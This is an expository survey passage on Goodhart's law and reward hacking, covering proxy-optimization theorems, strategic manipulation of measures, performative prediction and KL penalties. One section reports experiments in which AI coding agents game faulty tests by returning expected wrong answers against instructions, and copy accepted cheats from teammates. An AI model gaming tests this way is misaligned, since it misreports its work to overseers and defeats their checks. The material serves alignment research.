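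Theorem 2 gives the condition for this to be harmful. For every level u, the set of feasible worlds with V of at least u must be compact, meaning here that no attribute can move indefinitely far in either direction without the world becoming infeasible or worse than u. Then optimizing any proxy that omits an attribute will eventually push V down to u or below, however low u is, provided that the omitted attribute can fall far enough. Diminishing returns ensure compactness if resource use and benefits both add up across attributes and no attribute reaches a point where increasing it takes almost no resources. Without diminishing returns, the harm can disappear. If V were 2a + b, each unit moved from treatment to waits would raise V by 1, so the clinic could keep neglecting treatment without lowering V.

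How bad the outcome gets depends on how low the neglected attributes can fall. If treatment can't fall below zero, the clinic only returns to where it started. The paper's example, a recommender system, also has a natural floor. Its goal, V, is the sum of four attributes (ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being), and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. If the proxy is revenue plus engagement, optimization ends with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, so V is 14.1, while the maximum is 20. A system that started at 1, 1, 7 and 7, where V is 16, ends up worse, but one that started with V below 14.1 ends up better. Pushing an attribute below zero uses up the budget instead of freeing it, so the example doesn't strictly meet the conditions of Theorem 2, although Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell write that it does.

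The model's weakest assumption is that everything people value competes for one fixed budget. An agent that finds a cheaper way to run the clinic could improve both waiting times and treatment for a long time. The assumption is still plausible for some proxies. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* gives an informal version for language models, in which a single score represents truthfulness, tone and safety.

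The model also allows two remedies. If the agent has to leave the omitted attributes unchanged, a suitable proxy rises only when V does. Alternatively, people can keep revising the proxy so that it rewards whatever currently adds the most value per unit of budget. In the clinic, that means rewarding short waits until a = 2 and then stopping. Revising the proxy works only if the agent doesn't waste resources and people know how much they would value a little more of what they aren't measuring.

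### Almost every proxy disagrees with the goal somewhere

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, drop the budget and ask whether any imperfect proxy is safe across a very general class of environments. They use the Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning, in which an agent takes actions, moves between states and collects rewards. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. Two reward functions U and V are hackable if switching from some policy to another raises U and lowers V. Otherwise they are unhackable.

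Some imperfect proxies pass this test if the agent has few options. Suppose a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner, but the proxy rewards only the attic and the bedroom. If the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, the proxy is unhackable, because gaining a rewarded room always makes up for losing the kitchen. The proxy becomes hackable once the robot can act at random. Cleaning only the attic every time gives a proxy reward of U = 1 and a true value of V = 1. Cleaning the kitchen every time and the attic 90% of the time gives U = 0.9 and V = 1.9. The first policy scores higher on the proxy, even though the second is worth more to the owner.

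Skalse and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable. Over the set of all stochastic policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks policies exactly as the goal does (equivalence) or if one of the two reward functions rates every policy the same (triviality).

A policy's visit counts record how often it takes each action in each state, usually with later visits counting for less. Its expected reward is the sum of each count times the corresponding reward, so U and V are both linear functions of the counts. Each therefore has one direction in which it rises fastest. Let **u** and **v** be arrows of length 1 in these two directions, with an angle θ between them. A step along **u** − **v** changes U in proportion to 1 − cos θ and V in proportion to cos θ − 1, so U rises and V falls unless θ is zero. The set of stochastic policies has room for a small step in every relevant direction, so whenever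 θ is not zero, there are two policies such that switching from one to the other raises U and lowers V.

Considering only policies that score within some margin of the best, or only nearly deterministic ones, doesn't help, because both sets still have room for small steps. A finite list of policies may not have that room. Skalse and colleagues state that, for a finite list, an interesting unhackable proxy always exists if at least two policies have different visit counts. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this condition to require that the visit counts not all lie on one line. With only two policies, for instance, any proxy that isn't indifferent between them either agrees with the owner's preference or reverses it.

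The weakness is in the definition of hackability, which Skalse and colleagues themselves call arguably too strict. A single disagreement makes a proxy hackable, even if the disagreement is small and an optimizer is unlikely to encounter it. Suppose the three rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 3, and the proxy values each at 1. This proxy is hackable because it scores a clean attic and bedroom above a clean kitchen. But a robot that maximizes it will clean all three rooms, which is also best for the owner. Hackability therefore doesn't imply failure at the extreme. Predicting that failure requires knowing which policies the optimizer passes through and where it ends up.

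### Where the path turns

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) use the same geometry in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* to trace an optimizer's path. The visit counts of all policies form a convex polytope, a many-dimensional solid with flat faces. Its corners are the visit counts of deterministic policies. An optimizer that starts inside and climbs as steeply as possible moves straight along **u**. If the angle between the proxy and the goal is less than 90°, V rises too.

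Eventually the path hits a face. The optimizer can't continue in the same direction, so it moves along the face in whatever direction still raises U, which may lower V.

A two-dimensional example shows when this happens. Suppose U rises by 1 per unit of distance inside the polygon, and the path then hits a wall whose perpendicular is 30° from **u**. Along the wall, U rises by only 0.5 per unit. Suppose also that **v** tilts away from **u** on the same side as the perpendicular.

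| Angle between proxy and goal | Change in V per unit inside | Change in V per unit along the wall |
|---|---|---|
| 20° | +0.94 | +0.17 |
| 40° | +0.77 | −0.17 |

The proxy is at a 30° angle to the wall's perpendicular, so V falls along the wall if the angle between the proxy and the goal is greater than 30°. A path usually hits several faces, and the rate at which U rises can only decrease from one stretch to the next, so the risk that V will fall grows with optimization pressure.

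How far V falls depends on both the angle and how long the path follows the wall. In an example from *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), the true reward at the final goal is M, and the proxy is correct everywhere except at an intermediate goal, where it gives M/20. After reaching the final goal, the agent must wait a very long time for a similar reward, but it can collect M/20 at the intermediate goal any number of times. Maximizing the average proxy reward therefore means staying at the intermediate goal, where the error is small on each visit but can be repeated without limit.

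Karwowski and colleagues measured how often V falls in simulated environments, including grids, trees and randomly generated processes. They drew the true reward at random and made proxies by blending it with a second random reward. In 19.3% of 30,400 runs, V peaked and then declined as pressure increased. This figure includes any decline, however small, and doesn't show whether V fell below its starting level. Because the rewards were random, it also isn't an estimate for proxies that people design or train.

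They also derive a rule for stopping early. Suppose someone knows that the angle between proxy and goal is at most θ. Before each step, divide the gain in U by the distance the step covers in visit counts. If the result is less than sin θ times the steepest possible rate, stop. Below that limit, at least one goal within the angle θ would fall, and above it none would. In the example with the wall, U keeps rising at 0.5 of its steepest rate. For a θ of 20°, the limit is 0.34 and the optimizer can continue. For 40°, it is 0.64 and the optimizer has to stop at the wall. (The paper's pseudocode prints the inequality the wrong way round, but its Corollary 1 has it right.)

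The rule prevented every decline in their experiments, but stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of the true reward on average, depending on the environment. The losses were largest in a grid with a cliff and smallest in randomly generated environments, where the median loss was about 0.1%. The rule loses reward because it is designed for the worst goal within the angle. If the goal in the example tilted 40° the other way, V would rise by 0.94 per unit along the wall, and stopping would give up all of that gain.

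The weakest assumption is that someone knows θ. If the true angle is larger than assumed, V can fall as much as it would without the rule. Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance without a mathematical description of the gap between goal and proxy. A bound on the angle is such a description, but even with one, the rule only gives a safe place to stop, which may be well before V would begin to fall. The calculation also requires visit counts, which are hard to estimate for large systems.

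### How much information a safe proxy needs

In their paper on consequentialist objectives, Marklund and colleagues ask how much a proxy must convey about the goal for a highly capable agent to maximize the proxy safely. A consequentialist objective rewards outcomes regardless of the actions that led to them. In their model, the true reward of each outcome lies between −1 and 1. The designer has to fix the proxy before the agent learns its environment, meaning the probability of each outcome under each policy. The agent then chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

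They call an average result catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold set between two reference levels. The higher level, the contemporary value, is the best average true reward that an uninformed policy can achieve. The lower level, the primordial value, is the best average true reward from an agent that knows its environment perfectly but maximizes an uninformed reward function.

Marklund and colleagues illustrate the difference with a humanoid robot. An untrained robot moves its joints at random, falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot with a random reward function would rearrange the world to suit that function, and people would probably not survive. They therefore expect the primordial value to be near zero and the contemporary value much higher.

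The safety threshold S can be anywhere between the contemporary value and a lower limit q. This limit is the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of the true reward that the uninformed objective produces.

Theorem 1 gives the minimum number of bits of information about the true reward that the proxy must carry for the average result to reach S:

(1/p) · [S log₂(S/q) + (1 − S) log₂((1 − S)/(1 − q))].

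Here p measures how attainable outcomes are. In each environment, an agent that knows the environment can bring about a given outcome with some maximum probability. Averaging this maximum over the environments the designer considers possible gives one number per outcome, and p is the largest of these numbers.

The expression in square brackets is roughly the information needed to pick out one safe outcome, multiplied by S. Because any one safe outcome may be impossible in the agent's environment, the designer needs a contingency plan, a list of safe outcomes long enough that the agent can probably reach one of them. If each is attainable with probability p, the agent will have to go through about 1/p of them on average.

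Marklund and colleagues explain the proof with a simplified case, illustrated here with added numbers. Suppose 1% of outcomes are safe, with a reward of 1, and the rest have a reward of 0. Each outcome is attainable in one environment out of 1,000, and 90% of policies are safe. An agent that picks a policy at random gets an average reward of 0.9, while one that maximizes an arbitrary objective gets 0.01. Here q is 0.01. With a threshold of 0.5, the expression in brackets is 2.3 bits, so the proxy must carry at least 2,300 bits. If it carries less, an agent that maximizes it averages below 0.5, which is worse than the random agent's 0.9.

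For a coding agent that runs an energy grid, they suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes and that the list might need millions or billions of outcomes. The formula doesn't require numbers this large. The number of bits needed per outcome depends on how rare safe outcomes are, not on the length of a full description. If q is one in a million, p is one in a billion and the threshold is still 0.5, the minimum is about 9 billion bits, or 1.1 gigabytes, which is a lot of human feedback but far less than developers' collections of training text. A terabyte per outcome would require q to be smaller than one in 2 to the power of ten trillion. This is conceivable if a long sequence of events is safe only when every step goes right, since the share of safe sequences then shrinks exponentially with their length, but the theorem doesn't establish that the world works this way.

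### Does the outcome space already contain the conclusion?

Theorem 1 implies that a proxy needs a great deal of information, largely because the theorem assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from the same distribution. Under this assumption, learning that a million outcomes are safe provides no information about the next one, even if it differs from one of them only in a single line of a log file. A proxy can therefore do no better than a lookup table. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

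Their Theorem 2 relaxes the assumption by grouping outcomes into cells. Rewards are identical within a cell and independent between cells, and the agent knows the grouping. The formula stays the same except that p now refers to reaching any outcome in a cell. In the example with 1,000 environments, if an agent could reach any given cell in half of the environments, the minimum would fall from 2,300 bits to about 5.

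Marklund and colleagues argue that a cell of similar outcomes would be about as hard to attain as a single outcome, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable in the same environments. In the extreme version of this assumption, a deterministic environment makes either every outcome in a cell attainable or none of them. This seems wrong for their own example, the coding agent, where an outcome includes the requests and data the agent receives, such as weather readings. Two futures in which the grid runs safely through slightly different weather surely belong in the same cell, but at most one of them can happen in a given deterministic environment. Each exact future is therefore attainable in very few environments, even though "the grid runs safely" may be attainable in almost all of them. Whether a safe proxy needs many bits depends on whether good outcomes form a few broad groups or many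 small, scattered ones, and the theorem assumes a grouping without justifying it.

The gap between the two reference levels is also an assumption. If the environment were unrelated to the designer's preferences, every fixed policy and every agent with an arbitrary objective would earn the average reward over all outcomes, so the contemporary and primordial values would be equal. A gap exists only if uninformed policies lead to good outcomes more often than chance. In the simplified case, this holds because 90% of policies are assumed to be safe. The example of the robot that falls over makes the assumption reasonable, but anyone who doubts that competently pursuing a slightly wrong goal is disastrous will doubt it for the same reasons.

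The theorem quantifies the argument. Given the gap and the grouping, it converts the rarity of safe outcomes and the difficulty of reaching them into a minimum amount of information. A sceptic can then dispute specific quantities.

The theorem also idealizes the agent, which knows its environment and fully maximizes its proxy, whereas developers usually train a model for a limited time and then deploy it with fixed parameters. Marklund and colleagues leave open when such systems are safe. They hope an agent could also do better if it kept learning about people's preferences while it worked, which their model excludes.

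### Why limited capability can still help

The same paper contains a more hopeful result, which Marklund and colleagues call Goldilocks' Law (Theorem 3). It starts from a random choice among the best uninformed policies and applies exponential tilting, where λ sets the optimization pressure. However few bits the designer can convey, some proxy within that limit and some positive λ give an average true reward above the contemporary value, provided only that the starting policies sometimes differ in true value.

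The proof builds a proxy by multiplying the true reward by a small number η and adding independent noise. As λ rises from zero, the average true reward initially rises at a rate of η times the variance in true reward among the starting policies. This rate is positive, so a small enough amount of pressure must help.

The gain may be tiny. If η is 0.01 and the starting policies' true values have a standard deviation of 0.1, the initial rate is 0.0001 per unit of λ. The theorem shows only that some helpful proxy exists, and it doesn't give the best λ. For an arbitrary proxy, the initial rate is the covariance between proxy value and true value among the starting policies, averaged over the possible environments and preferences. The sign of an ordinary correlation in the base distribution predicts whether very weak optimization raises or lowers V, but the correlation doesn't reliably predict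 the effect of strong optimization.

If all policies are equally good for someone with no information, Theorems 1 and 3 can apply to the same proxy. With too few bits, the true reward first rises above the contemporary value and then, under strong enough pressure, falls below the safety threshold. The theorems imply a turning point in between but don't provide a way to calculate it.

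## What changes when the proxy has other causes or people respond to it?

The theorems about tails describe how selection affects a fixed joint distribution of goal and proxy. Assuming a fixed distribution is reasonable when someone chooses among finished options. But the distribution can change when someone raises the proxy directly, or when people learn what a measure is for and act on it. The taxonomy calls these cases causal and adversarial, and each has its own mathematical theory.

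### Observing a high score and producing one

Suppose a streaming service wants subscribers to stay for a long time (V) and uses the hours they watch as a proxy (U). Both depend on how interested a subscriber is in the films on offer (C):

U = C + N₁ and V = C + N₂,

where C and the noise terms N₁ and N₂ are independent and normal with mean 0 and variance 1. This is the shared-cause model from the taxonomy, in which selecting on U works but forcing U up does not. Among subscribers observed at a proxy value of u, the average goal is

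E[V | U = u] = u/2.

Now suppose the service sets U to u itself, for example by playing the next episode automatically. Statisticians write this as do(U = u) to distinguish it from observing that U equals u. Nobody's interest has changed, so V stays where it was:

E[V | do(U = u)] = 0.

All the added viewing time goes into the error, X = U − V.

More data from the same population can't reveal the problem, because other causal models produce exactly the same data. In the second and third models below, the cause has variance 2 and the noise has variance 1.5.

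| Model | Average V among subscribers observed at u | Average V if the service sets U to u |
|---|---|---|
| Interest causes both | u/2 | 0 |
| Watching makes people stay (V = U/2 + noise) | u/2 | u/2 |
| Loyal people watch more (U = V/2 + noise) | u/2 | 0 |

In all three models, U and V have the same joint normal distribution, so a billion subscriber records would fit each model equally well. A small experiment could distinguish the second model from the other two. If the service raises U by 2 for 100 randomly chosen subscribers and compares them with 100 others, the second model predicts a difference of 1 in V and the other two predict none, with a standard error of only 0.2.

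Even companies that run many experiments can mistake a correlation among users for an effect. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (Chou, Gray and colleagues, 2025) describes how this happens at Netflix. Highly engaged users also tend to stay longer, whether or not raising engagement makes anyone stay. If chance puts more of these users in one group of an experiment, both engagement and retention look better in that group.

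For example, suppose that product changes have unrelated effects on the proxy and the goal, each with variance 1. Suppose also that the measurement noise in each has variance 1 and that the two noise terms have a correlation of 0.5. The measured effects then have a correlation of 0.25, however many experiments the company runs. If it launches every change that appears to raise the proxy, it will seem to gain 0.14 in V per experiment but will actually gain nothing.

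Running larger experiments reduces this bias, but running more experiments of the same size does not. Chou and colleagues remove most of it by choosing the winner on one set of data and evaluating it on another. They applied this method to 123 past experiments and estimated that a new decision rule would have produced a 33% larger gain in Netflix's main metric. The company adopted the rule.

### The error grows with the stakes

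Often the people being measured change the proxy themselves. Let V be a person's skill, with variance 1. Each person manipulates their score by b·G, where b is the stakes and G is their ability to game the measure. G also has a variance of 1 and is independent of skill. The score is then

U = V + bG,

and its correlation with skill is 1/√(1 + b²). This is 1 when nothing depends on the score, 0.71 when b = 1 and 0.32 when b = 3. Someone who tests the measure before attaching consequences to it will therefore find it perfect.

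If V and G are normal, the score at any fixed b is an ordinary noisy proxy, and stricter selection always raises the average V. But stricter selection can raise the stakes. The table assumes that b increases by 1 each time the share of applicants accepted falls by a factor of ten.

| Applicants accepted | Stakes b | Average V if nobody responds | Average V if applicants respond |
|---|---|---|---|
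| Top 50% | 0.3 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Top 10% | 1 | 1.76 | 1.24 |
| Top 5% | 1.3 | 2.06 | 1.26 |
| Top 1% | 2 | 2.67 | 1.19 |
| Top 0.1% | 3 | 3.37 | 1.06 |
| One in a million | 6 | 4.95 | 0.81 |

The average V peaks when about 5% get in, then slowly falls toward the baseline as fewer get in. V and U are jointly normal at every level of stakes, so the turning point comes entirely from the applicants' response. The turning point depends on how fast the stakes grow, and if b leveled off, the average V would keep rising.

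Frankel and Kartik (2019) study this effect in a more general model in *Muddled Information*. They distinguish a person's "natural action", what the person would do without any incentive to impress, from the person's gaming ability. As the stakes rise, people's behavior reveals less about their natural action and more about their gaming ability. In the example above, the correlation between the score and gaming ability is 0 when b = 0, 0.71 when b = 1, and 0.95 when b = 3.

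Skill and gaming ability may also be related. In a later paper, *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, Frankel and Kartik (2019) suggest the correlation is probably positive for students, since wealthier families can provide both better schooling and more test preparation. It may be negative for online sellers, because those who buy fake reviews may also skimp on quality.

A negative correlation can make selection harmful. If the correlation is −0.5, the covariance between U and V is 1 − 0.5b, which reaches zero at b = 2. At b = 3, the top 1% of scorers have an average V of −0.50, below the baseline of 0. Frankel and Kartik (2020) note the same reversal in slides on their paper, where a higher score indicates a lower natural action if people respond strongly enough.

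### How much weight should a score get?

Frankel and Kartik also ask how someone should use a score that people can manipulate. In their model, a designer, such as a lender, gives each person an allocation of w·U plus a constant, where U is the person's score, and wants this allocation to be as close as possible to V. The weight w sets the stakes, so people respond with a score of U = V + wG. As before, V and G are independent and each has a variance of 1.

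A naive designer collects data before the score matters, finds that U equals V and chooses a weight of 1. People then start to manipulate their scores, and a regression on the new data gives a weight of 1/(1 + 1²) = 0.5. Once the designer adopts this weight, people manipulate less and the next regression gives 0.8. Further rounds give 0.61 and 0.73, and the weight eventually settles at 0.68.

This is still not the best choice. If the constant corrects for the average amount of manipulation, the average squared error is

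(1 − w)² + w⁴.

The first term is the loss from giving too little weight to skill, and the second is the loss from rewarding manipulation. The total is 0.318 at a weight of 0.68 and 0.289 at the best weight, 0.59. Because 0.68 is the best weight for the data it produces, lowering it slightly barely increases the loss on that data. But lowering it also reduces manipulation, which makes the data more informative.

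The designer has to keep the weight at 0.59 even though a regression on the resulting data would give 0.74. A bank in a competitive market may be unable to do this, because rivals that used the data more fully would have an advantage. The naive weight of 1 has an error of 1, the same as ignoring the score and giving everyone the average allocation. If the designer also fails to correct for the average amount of manipulation, using the score is worse than ignoring it.

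A designer who knows how widely people's responses to incentives vary compared with their skill, and how the two are correlated, can find the best weight without knowing any individual's costs. Tripling the standard deviation of gaming ability would lower the best weight from 0.59 to 0.33.

Repeated refitting is a central topic in performative prediction, the study of models that change the data they are meant to predict. *Performative Prediction* (2020) distinguishes stable points, which fit the data they produce at least as well as any other model does, from performative optima, which have the lowest error once people have responded. In the example above, 0.68 is the stable point and 0.59 is the optimum.

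Refitting doesn't always reach a stable point. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives a condition that guarantees it will: when the model changes, the data must shift by less than a limit that depends on the shape of the error function. In the example with three times the spread in gaming ability, refitting ends up alternating between weights of 0.87 and 0.13, so the designer relies heavily on the score in one round and almost ignores it in the next.

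*Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that repeated refitting can also converge to the worst available model. Suppose a model has one adjustable number θ, its error on a data point z is ½θ² − θz, and using the model makes z average 0.7θ. The best θ for any set of data is the average of z, so each refit multiplies θ by 0.7 and θ shrinks to zero. But the average error after people respond is ½θ² − 0.7θ² = −0.2θ², which is highest when θ is zero.

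*Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025), a survey, notes that performative prediction assumes that data respond smoothly to the model and does not model people's utilities. It therefore does not require knowing their costs. But using the guarantee requires knowing how sensitive the data are to the model, which may be difficult to measure without deploying several models and observing the responses.

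### Correcting for manipulation at a known cost

Charles Goodhart co-wrote a mathematical treatment of his law nearly fifty years after proposing it. In *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, Hennessy and Goodhart (2023) assume that a statistician has unmanipulated historical data. The statistician publishes a linear prediction model, and future applicants manipulate their data to get higher predictions. All applicants face the same manipulation costs, which the statistician knows.

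Suppose that changing a feature by an amount a takes effort ca²/2. Applicants will then change a feature with coefficient w by w/c, which raises their prediction by w²/c. With two features, coefficients of 2 and 1, and c = 5, every prediction is too high by (4 + 1)/5 = 1. The statistician can fix this by subtracting 1 from each prediction.

The correction restores accuracy but doesn't stop the manipulation, because any applicant who stopped would get a lower prediction than the rest. Each applicant still loses 0.5 by manipulating and gains nothing overall. Methods that keep coefficients small, such as ridge regression, reduce both the bias and this loss.

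The right correction depends on the form of the costs. For financial statements, the cost of changing a figure may depend on the percentage change. Applicants then inflate large values by more than small ones, and the statistician has to lower the coefficient. For example, with c = 4 and an original coefficient of 2, the corrected coefficient is 1.46. Applicants inflate the feature by 37%, and 1.46 × 1.37 is about 2, so the predictions are correct. In some cases no correction works. With c = 4, no coefficient can reproduce the effect of an original coefficient below −1, because applicants shrink the feature more as the penalty on it grows.

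Hennessy and Goodhart propose a more general procedure for other cases. For each candidate model, the statistician calculates how people in the historical data would have manipulated their features if they had faced that model. The statistician then picks the model that predicts best from the manipulated features.

These exact corrections are possible because the statistician can work out how much each person manipulates. In Frankel and Kartik's model, the designer can't tell whether a high score comes from skill or from gaming ability. If everyone had the same gaming ability, the score would reveal skill perfectly, whatever the stakes.

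*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) applies similar reasoning to yes-or-no decisions. A "Jury" publishes a rule, and a "Contestant" who knows the rule can change their features at a cost. The Jury wants its decisions to be right for the Contestant's original features. Acceptance is worth 2 more than rejection to the Contestant, who will therefore change their features to gain acceptance if the cost is less than 2.

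Their example is a school that considers the number of books in a pupil's home, which predicts academic success but is easy to manipulate. Suppose the pupils who would do well are exactly those with more than 100 books, and each new book costs 0.05. Parents will buy up to 39 books to get their child admitted. If the school requires 140 books, it admits exactly the pupils who would do well, but many of their parents have to buy books that nobody will read.

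Hardt and colleagues extend this method to a broad class of costs they call separable. Roughly, each set of features is assigned a number, and the cost of moving from one set to another is the difference between their numbers. An efficient algorithm can learn a nearly optimal rule for these costs from labeled examples. Finding such a rule for costs in general is NP-hard, so there is probably no fast method that always works. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that even a locally optimal rule is hard to find.

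The Jury also has to know the costs. Hardt and colleagues tested how much errors in them matter, using 7,076 posts, half of them spam, from the Brazilian social network Apontador. They gave their algorithm a deliberately inaccurate cost function and let simulated spammers respond according to a different one. The algorithm still outperformed a standard classifier, even when the spammers made only small changes. This suggests that the costs needn't be exact, but the experiment didn't test whether real spammers respond as the model assumes.

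### Gaming or improvement?

People can respond to a measure by getting better at what it is supposed to measure, but the models so far treat every response as gaming. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, define improvement as the average V after people respond minus the average V before. They say the rule encourages improvement if this difference is positive and gaming otherwise.

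For example, a software company might favor job applicants who contribute to open-source projects. If contributing builds skill, the policy can make applicants better engineers. If skilled people simply tend to contribute more, extra contributions will raise applicants' scores but not their skill.

Miller and colleagues prove that designing incentives for improvement requires this kind of causal knowledge. Suppose someone had a method that always found a rule encouraging improvement, or reported that none exists. By applying it once to each pair of directly linked variables, they could work out which one causes the other. Observational data can't settle this in general, so they can't be enough to design the incentives either. The proof assumes that changing a cause can always improve its effect. Experiments can supply the missing knowledge, so the result doesn't rule out good incentives.

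Causal knowledge is not enough without knowledge of costs. In one of their examples, which we can think of in terms of a school, study increases knowledge (V) and knowledge increases a test score (U). The school rewards only the score, and pupils can change both their study time and their score directly. The effect on knowledge depends on whether doing one makes the other cheaper or more expensive:

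| Cost of raising study and score together | Change in score | Change in knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Less than the two separate costs | +1.12 | +0.5 |
| More than the two separate costs | +1.12 | −0.5 |

In both rows, the cost of changing study by a and the score by d is 0.56a² + 0.56d² plus an interaction term, which is −0.5ad in the first row and +0.5ad in the second. The causal diagram, the reward and the rise in scores are the same in both rows, but in the second the pupils end up knowing less than they would have with no reward.

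Some earlier research on strategic classification avoids the problem by assuming a cost function in which actions cost more the more they improve V, and actions that don't improve it are free. Miller and colleagues show that constructing this function requires the same causal knowledge.

### AI agents that copy each other's cheating

AI agents can also respond to how their work is evaluated. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with a total of 20,111 agents, most of them running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so correct code failed that test. The usual way to pass was to cheat, for example by writing code that returned the expected wrong answer. The instructions forbade this and told agents to report tasks they couldn't complete as specified.

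Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. When Vaid added one sentence telling lone agents that a submission would count as accepted if it passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated. In a comparison group without this sentence, where agents had access to an empty record of teammates' work, 4 of 68 did.

Seeing other agents cheat had an even larger effect. In teams that shared a record of earlier submissions, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a cheat that the tests had accepted, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. In a further experiment, Vaid controlled what the record contained. When the record showed one accepted cheat rather than none, the cheating rate of gpt-5.6-luna rose from 44% to 96%, that of gpt-5.6-terra rose from 17% to 58%, and that of gpt-4.1 rose from 9% to 86%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it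 could see an accepted cheat.

In these experiments, agents' errors depend on one another and can change during optimization. Accepting a submission because it passes the tests selects on the proxy and changes what other agents submit next. As a rough illustration, suppose each agent in a team initially cheats with 7% probability, independently of the others, and the tests accept every cheat. If agents then cheat at the rates of 94% and 4% above, about 27% of second-round submissions would be cheats in a team of four and about 66% in a team of 16, whereas testing agents one at a time would suggest 7% for both.

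Agents often cheated even after seeing that earlier cheats had been rejected. When the record showed an accepted cheat, 96% of agents cheated. The rate fell to 68% when an added line said that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalized the agent responsible. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated. A Contestant who weighed costs against rewards would have little reason to copy a rejected submission. Vaid suggests that agents treat an accepted cheat as permission, and that any visible cheat also shows them a method that works.

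Vaid also placed agents in networks of 256, where each could see the unlabeled work of six neighbors. Each network contained one agent that always cheated and 64 that were always honest. On one problem, the share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. When the honest agents posted warnings that the test was faulty, the share reached only 12%. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. That comparison may overstate the influence of neighbors, because agents weren't randomly assigned to have cheating neighbors after the first round.

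Cheating sometimes carried over to a new problem. Within a single conversation, 70% of agents who had seen an accepted cheat on one problem cheated on the next, where the record was empty, compared with 32% of agents who had started with an empty record. But the spread of cheating also depended heavily on the task. When Vaid gave networks of agents a second problem, none of the 3,055 submissions was a cheat, even though each network still contained an agent that cheated in every round.

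## Does keeping a model close to its starting point protect against heavy-tailed error?

A reward model learns from people's choices between ordinary outputs, so its scores are most reliable for outputs like those. Tuning pushes a language model toward whatever outputs score highest, which may be quite different from the ones people compared. Developers penalize KL divergence from the starting model, hoping that the reward model's errors will stay small as long as the tuned model stays close to it. Some adjust the penalty's strength, β, during training to hold the divergence near a target.

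Kwa and colleagues prove that keeping a model close to its starting point can fail to protect against heavy-tailed error. A model can have an arbitrarily small KL divergence from its starting point and still get an enormous average reward without producing better outputs.

### Enormous rewards at almost no cost

The KL divergence averages, over the tuned model's outputs, the logarithm of how many times more likely tuning has made each output. An output that the tuned model rarely produces therefore adds little to the divergence, even if tuning has made it a trillion times more likely. That output can still dominate the average reward if its own reward is large enough.

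For any heavy-tailed distribution with a finite mean, there is another distribution whose mean is as high as we like and whose KL divergence from the first is as small as we like (Theorem 1). We can construct it by choosing a threshold t and raising the chance of exceeding t to c/t, for some constant c. This makes all values above t more likely by the same factor and all values below t slightly less likely.

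Suppose the chance that a reward exceeds x is 1/x³ (for x of at least 1), so the average reward is 1.5. Rewards above t average 1.5t. Moving a probability of 10/t above t therefore raises the average reward by about 15, whatever t is. If p = 10/t is the new chance of exceeding t and q = 1/t³ is the old one, the KL divergence is

p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

The table shows this KL divergence in nats, along with the divergence for the same move under two light-tailed rewards, whose averages rise by about 10.

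| Threshold t | Outputs above t after the move | Power law, 1/x³ | Exponential, mean 1 | Standard normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10 | 1.06 | 9.7 | 500 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.15 | 9.9 | 5,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0003 | 10.0 | 5,000,000 |

The KL divergence from the starting model is roughly p times −log q. As t rises, p shrinks like 1/t. For the exponential tail, −log q equals t, so the divergence stays roughly constant. For the power law, −log q is only 3 log t, so the divergence goes to zero. It also goes to zero for every other heavy tail, because heavy tails fall more slowly than any exponential.

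Theorem 2 gives the opposite result for light tails. Limiting the KL divergence then also limits the average, which approaches its starting value as the divergence goes to zero. For a standard normal distribution, for example, a divergence of d nats can move the average by at most √(2d), which is 0.55 for 0.15 nats and 0.02 for 0.0003 nats.

Theorem 3 extends the first result from distributions of rewards to language models. It assumes that the model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and that the reward depends only on the finished text. Both assumptions hold in ordinary tuning on human feedback. We can then make every text that scores above t more likely by the same factor if the model chooses each token with the matching conditional probability.

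Theorem 2 also applies to the goal V. If V has a standard normal distribution, the average V of the model in the last row of the table must be within 0.02 of the baseline. The model behaves almost exactly like the starting model, except that one output in 100,000 has an extremely high score. Kwa and colleagues call this return to baseline catastrophic, and here it doesn't require the error to be independent of V.

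A small KL divergence also keeps the average V from falling far, however badly the reward model errs, as long as V has a light lower tail. This protection weakens as the divergence grows. At 10 nats, the average of a normally distributed V could move by 4.5 standard deviations in either direction.

### When a KL penalty is enough

KL penalties work well if the error is independent of V and has a sufficiently light tail. The penalized reward is highest under exponential tilting by exp(U/β), and because U = V + X,

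exp(U/β) = exp(V/β) · exp(X/β).

If V and X are independent in the base distribution, they stay independent after this reweighting. The distribution of V is then its base distribution multiplied by exp(V/β), whatever the distribution of X, so the average V is the same as if developers had tuned on V itself with the same β. For a standard normal V, this average is 1/β, which rises without limit as β shrinks. As in the normal model, the error only increases the KL divergence needed to reach a given average V.

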